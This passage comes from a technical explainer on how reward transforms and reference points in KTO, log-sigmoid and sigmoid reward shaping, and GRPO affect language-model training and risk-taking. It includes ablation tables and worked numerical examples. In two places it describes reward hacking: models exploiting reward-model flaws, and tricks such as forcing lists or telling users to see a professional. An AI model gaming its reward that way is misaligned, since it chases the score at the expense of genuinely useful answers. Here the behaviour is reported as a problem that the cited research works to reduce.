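If each of an answer's 100 words has become 10% more likely, R is 100 × log 1.1, or about 9.5. An answer that has become less likely has a negative R.

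KTO then applies a value function to R. The exponent in the usual prospect-theory curve makes training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function σ, also called a sigmoid. This is the S-shaped curve that Chandak used, with an upper limit of 1:

```
σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

desirable answer:     value = λ_D × σ( β(R − z0) )
undesirable answer:   value = λ_U × σ( β(z0 − R) )
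```

Training raises these values, which makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The setting β controls how quickly the curve flattens. The two multipliers take the place of loss aversion, but both default to 1, so the standard version has none.

The reference point is z0, the average implied reward of the answers the current model would give. This average is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the current model is from its starting version. It is 0 at the start of training and grows as the model moves away. With z0 = 2 and β = 0.1, the answer with R = 9.5 has a value of 0.68 if labeled desirable and 0.32 if labeled undesirable.

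Generating new answers to measure z0 would be slow, so KTO estimates it from each small batch of training examples:

1. It pairs each prompt with the answer to a different prompt.
2. It calculates R for these mismatched pairs and takes the average.
3. If the average is negative, it uses 0 instead, since a KL divergence cannot be negative.
4. It uses the result as z0 for the whole batch and treats it as a constant when calculating gradients.

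The correctly matched answers would give a poor estimate because people often chose them as especially good or bad examples, so their implied rewards tend to be extreme. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge their estimate is biased. They say a designer can set z0 to 0 if the model has already trained on the same desirable answers, because the estimate then quickly approaches zero.

### What the 2024 ablations showed

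Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the parts of KTO by changing one at a time. For each version, they trained the language model Zephyr for one pass over the same feedback data. The table gives each version's scores on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) and questions in several languages (TyDi QA).

| Version | GSM8K | BBH | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 |
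| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 |
| Reference fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 |
| Concave everywhere (log σ) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 |

The standard version was best on the first two tests, and using the estimated reference raised the score by about four points on each. On TyDi QA, the concave version did better. Halving λ_D lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, a bigger drop than the one caused by replacing the S-shaped curve with a concave one. Each version has only one score, so it is hard to know how much of a four-point difference is due to chance.

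These results do not show that a convex loss region leads to better decisions under risk, because a model in KTO training never chooses between a gamble and a sure reward. It learns from answers that were collected beforehand, and the slope of the curve determines each answer's weight. The next table gives this weight for a desirable answer, as a multiple of β, with β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1.

| R − z0 | Standard KTO | Concave everywhere | Straight line |
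|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 1 |
| −20 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 1 |

The standard and concave versions differ mainly in the first two rows. If the model has become much less likely to give an answer labeled desirable, the concave curve gives that answer nearly full weight, while the standard curve gives it almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that giving it little weight can help because the label may be wrong. However, the model may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. The convex region therefore acts as a filter for noisy data, and z0 determines which examples it filters out.

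The straight line never reduces the weight of any example, so training keeps lowering the probability of undesirable answers, however unlikely they already are. This may be why the BBH score collapsed, though the ablation does not test that explanation.

### Later versions of KTO

More recent work has mostly extended KTO to new tasks and models. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds feedback on the individual steps of a mathematical solution, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write code. Both keep the logistic curve and z0 for judging the final answer. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to models that generate text by diffusion. These extensions suggest that z0 is practical, but they aren't independent evidence that it improves results.

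*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes a revised version for making a model forget selected information. It changes the curve to the logarithm of the sigmoid and measures the reference on a fixed answer, "I don't know."

KTO leaves out probability weighting because people do not see the full range of answers a model could give. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with KTO, later reintroduced the idea by adding human-like distortions of probability to KTO and other training objectives. Models trained this way on previously collected answers performed as well as models trained on fresh ones, and training was up to six times faster. The distortions also affect what the model learns from, but they do not make it overvalue long shots as a weighted objective does.

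### When the model maximizes a transformed reward

In another common approach, designers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then generates answers and learns to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. If the designers first apply a curve to the score, the language model learns to raise the average of the transformed score instead, and the curve's reference point affects how much risk it takes.

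Suppose one way of answering always scores −2, while another scores 0 or −4 with equal probability. This kind of choice arises when a language model cannot predict which answers will score well. For example, writing longer answers might raise the score on half of the prompts and lower it on the rest. The table compares two curves, σ(R − r) and log σ(R − r), where R is now the reward model's score and r is the reference point.

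| Reference point | Sigmoid: sure −2 | Sigmoid: gamble | Log-sigmoid: sure −2 | Log-sigmoid: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.26 | −2.13 | −2.36 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −1.13 |
| −4 | 0.88 | 0.74 | −0.13 | −0.36 |

With the sigmoid, the model gambles when r = 0 and takes the sure score when r = −4, the floor. At r = −2 it is indifferent, because the curve has no loss aversion. With the log-sigmoid, it prefers the sure score at every reference point. That curve is concave everywhere and almost straight far below r, so it resembles the modified value functions suggested earlier for a designer who cannot trust any floor.

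The sigmoid also gives very bad results nearly the same value as moderately bad ones. With r = 0, a sure score of −6 has a value of about 0.002, while a 10% chance of 0 and a 90% chance of −20 has a value of 0.05. The model therefore takes the gamble, even though the gamble's average score is −18. With the log-sigmoid, the values are about −6 and −18, so the model takes the sure score.

### How the designers picked their references

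In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived the log-sigmoid by defining a good answer as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference answer. Under the usual model of preferences, the probability that an answer is good is σ(R − r), where R is its reward and r is the reference answer's reward. The logarithm of this probability is the natural quantity to maximize.

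The reference differed by goal. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that." For helpfulness, it was meant to be the score of a good answer that the model could realistically produce. For each prompt, 64 answers were sampled from the starting model. Their scores were used to train a predictor, and r was set at the estimated 85th percentile for each prompt. About 85% of the starting model's answers therefore scored below the reference, and with a plain sigmoid, all of these would have been in the convex region.

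Training with the transformed reward produced better answers than training with the raw one at every distance from the starting model, according to two AI judges. It also reduced tricks that raise the score without improving the answer, such as turning everything into a list or telling users to consult a professional. There were fewer very high and very low scores, as a concave curve should produce, although Wang and colleagues did not test the model on gambles.

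Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid curve made no difference. Applying the curve with r = 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward. A reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all its scores for one prompt would fit the data equally well. A score of 0 may therefore be excellent on one prompt and terrible on another, so a designer can't use a single number as the floor for every prompt.

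When a model has two goals, the references also determine how it balances them. Wang and colleagues add the two transformed scores, so lowering the reference for one goal makes that goal's curve flatten sooner and shifts the model's effort to the other. In one experiment, they raised the helpfulness reference from the median to the 75th percentile to adjust this balance.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, chose the plain sigmoid. Their reference is the score of the starting model's answer to the same prompt. By default they average the sigmoid values over ten such answers, but they found that one answer was enough. They wanted a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off, because very high scores often come from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

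In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained the small model Gemma2-2B with several methods, then had another AI compare each trained version's answers with the starting model's. After adjusting for length, the version trained on raw rewards won 0.1% of comparisons, the log-sigmoid version 47.6%, and the sigmoid version 70.8%. But the log-sigmoid version also had a higher reference, at the 85th percentile, so these results do not show which curve is better. The sigmoid helped less with a training method that does not use a separate network to predict future reward. Fu and colleagues think much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from making such a network more stable.

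They also tested a steep sigmoid centered 3 points above the reference answer's score. The model improved slowly at first, which they attribute to the curve's small slope at the initial scores, and later began to exploit the reward model. They did not measure risk-taking in any of these experiments, but the usual reference could encourage it, because about half of the model's answers at the start of training score below the reference answer, where the sigmoid is convex.

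### Subtracting a group average

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is widely used to train models on problems with checkable answers. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the training program compares each score with the group's average:

```
advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores
```

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the group average, which resembles an expected-value benchmark, does not create a convex loss region. Suppose a group's scores are 0, −4, −2 and −2, where the first two come from the gamble in the earlier example. The average is −2, so the gamble's advantages are +2 and −2, which cancel, and the sure answers' advantages are 0. Training favors neither option because every point of loss still counts equally after the subtraction.

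Bay and Yearick (2026) argue in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that any baseline that does not depend on the particular answer leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces its random variation. The group average includes the answer's own score, but this only shrinks each score's difference from the baseline by the same factor, 7/8 in a group of eight.

### What dividing by the spread changes

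Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. When every answer is either right or wrong, ordinary training raises the success rate p. Bay and Yearick explain that GRPO with large groups instead raises 2 × arcsin(√p), and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes GRPO's objective as close to arcsin(√p). This curve is concave when p is below one half and convex when p is above it.

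GRPO therefore scores success rates of 80% and 100% on two prompts higher than 90% on both, although the average is the same. On any single prompt, a higher success rate still scores better. The curve affects how much weight training gives each prompt, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a difficulty bias, but it gives the model no incentive to gamble on a particular right-or-wrong question.

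The division can encourage gambling when scores take more than two values. Suppose a safe answer always scores −2, while a risky one has a 99% chance of scoring 0 and a 1% chance of scoring −1,000, for an average of −10. A group contains four answers of each kind.

- **No disaster (96% of groups):** the standard deviation is 1, and the four risky answers have a total advantage of +4.
- **One disaster (almost all the rest):** the four risky answers have a total of −496 before the division. The standard deviation is about 330, so the total afterwards is only −1.5.

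Averaged over many groups, the risky answers get a total of −16 without division by the standard deviation and +3.8 with it. Training with the division therefore makes the model more likely to choose the risky answer. Making the disaster a thousand times worse would hardly change this, because the standard deviation would grow too. The effect resembles that of reward clipping, and changing the reference point would not prevent it.

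Larger groups solve the problem in this example. With 1,000 answers per group, half of each kind, more than 99% of groups include a disaster, and training favors the safe answer. But Bay and Yearick note that developers often use groups of 8 or 16. It is simpler to remove the division by the standard deviation, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO makes models overconfident about random outcomes. It classifies the standard version as biased and the version without the division as proportional to an unbiased one.

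### Variants that add curvature

Some recent versions of GRPO deliberately apply a curve to the advantages. In *MDP-GRPO*, Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow several instructions at once, such as using a required ending and avoiding certain words, and scored them by the fraction of instructions they followed. They applied an S-shaped curve to each advantage and multiplied negative values by 2 and positive ones by 1.25.

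This makes the value curve convex below the group average. An answer certain to fall one standard deviation below the average gets a value of −1.33. An even chance of matching the average or falling two standard deviations below it gets −0.92, so the gamble has the higher value. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues added the curve to limit the size of updates and penalize broken instructions, and did not test for gambling.

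The curve had mixed effects on performance. With groups of eight, it raised the share of prompts on which a Gemma model followed every instruction from 62.4% to 65.8% on a standard benchmark. On the researchers' own test set, it lowered a Llama model's share from 24.8% to 23.6%.

They tried a second kind of reference point, which depends on more than the group. When they set it halfway between the group's average and a perfect score, training became unstable and the model earned less reward than with ordinary GRPO. When they set it at the group's average or the score for following half the instructions, whichever was higher, the model did about as well as with ordinary GRPO or slightly better. They suggest that the higher reference point made the updates too strong, so this failure is not evidence of gambling.

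Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, wanted more risk-seeking. Ordinary training often makes a model repeat the kinds of solutions it already prefers. Their objective is

```
(1/β) × log( average of e^(β × score) )
```

with β above 0, which gives high scores extra influence. In a test with 100 options, they started a policy near an option worth 0.6, while the best option was worth 1. The ordinary policy stayed near 0.6, and policies with β of at least 4 found the best option. On six mathematical benchmarks, their method made language models more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, without lowering their success rate on a single attempt. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) extends this approach to diffusion language models, which reveal an answer over several rounds, by letting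 the risk-sensitive advantage depend on what the model has revealed so far.

When scores are only 0 or 1, the best policy on a single prompt is still to be right as often as possible, so this objective does not make a model gamble there. It mainly shifts effort toward harder prompts. With a wider range of scores, it favors gambles. At β = 1, an even chance of 0 or −4 counts the same as a sure −0.67. The objective is exponential, like Forethought's curve, so moving the reference point would not make the model cautious. The designer would have to reduce β or make it negative.
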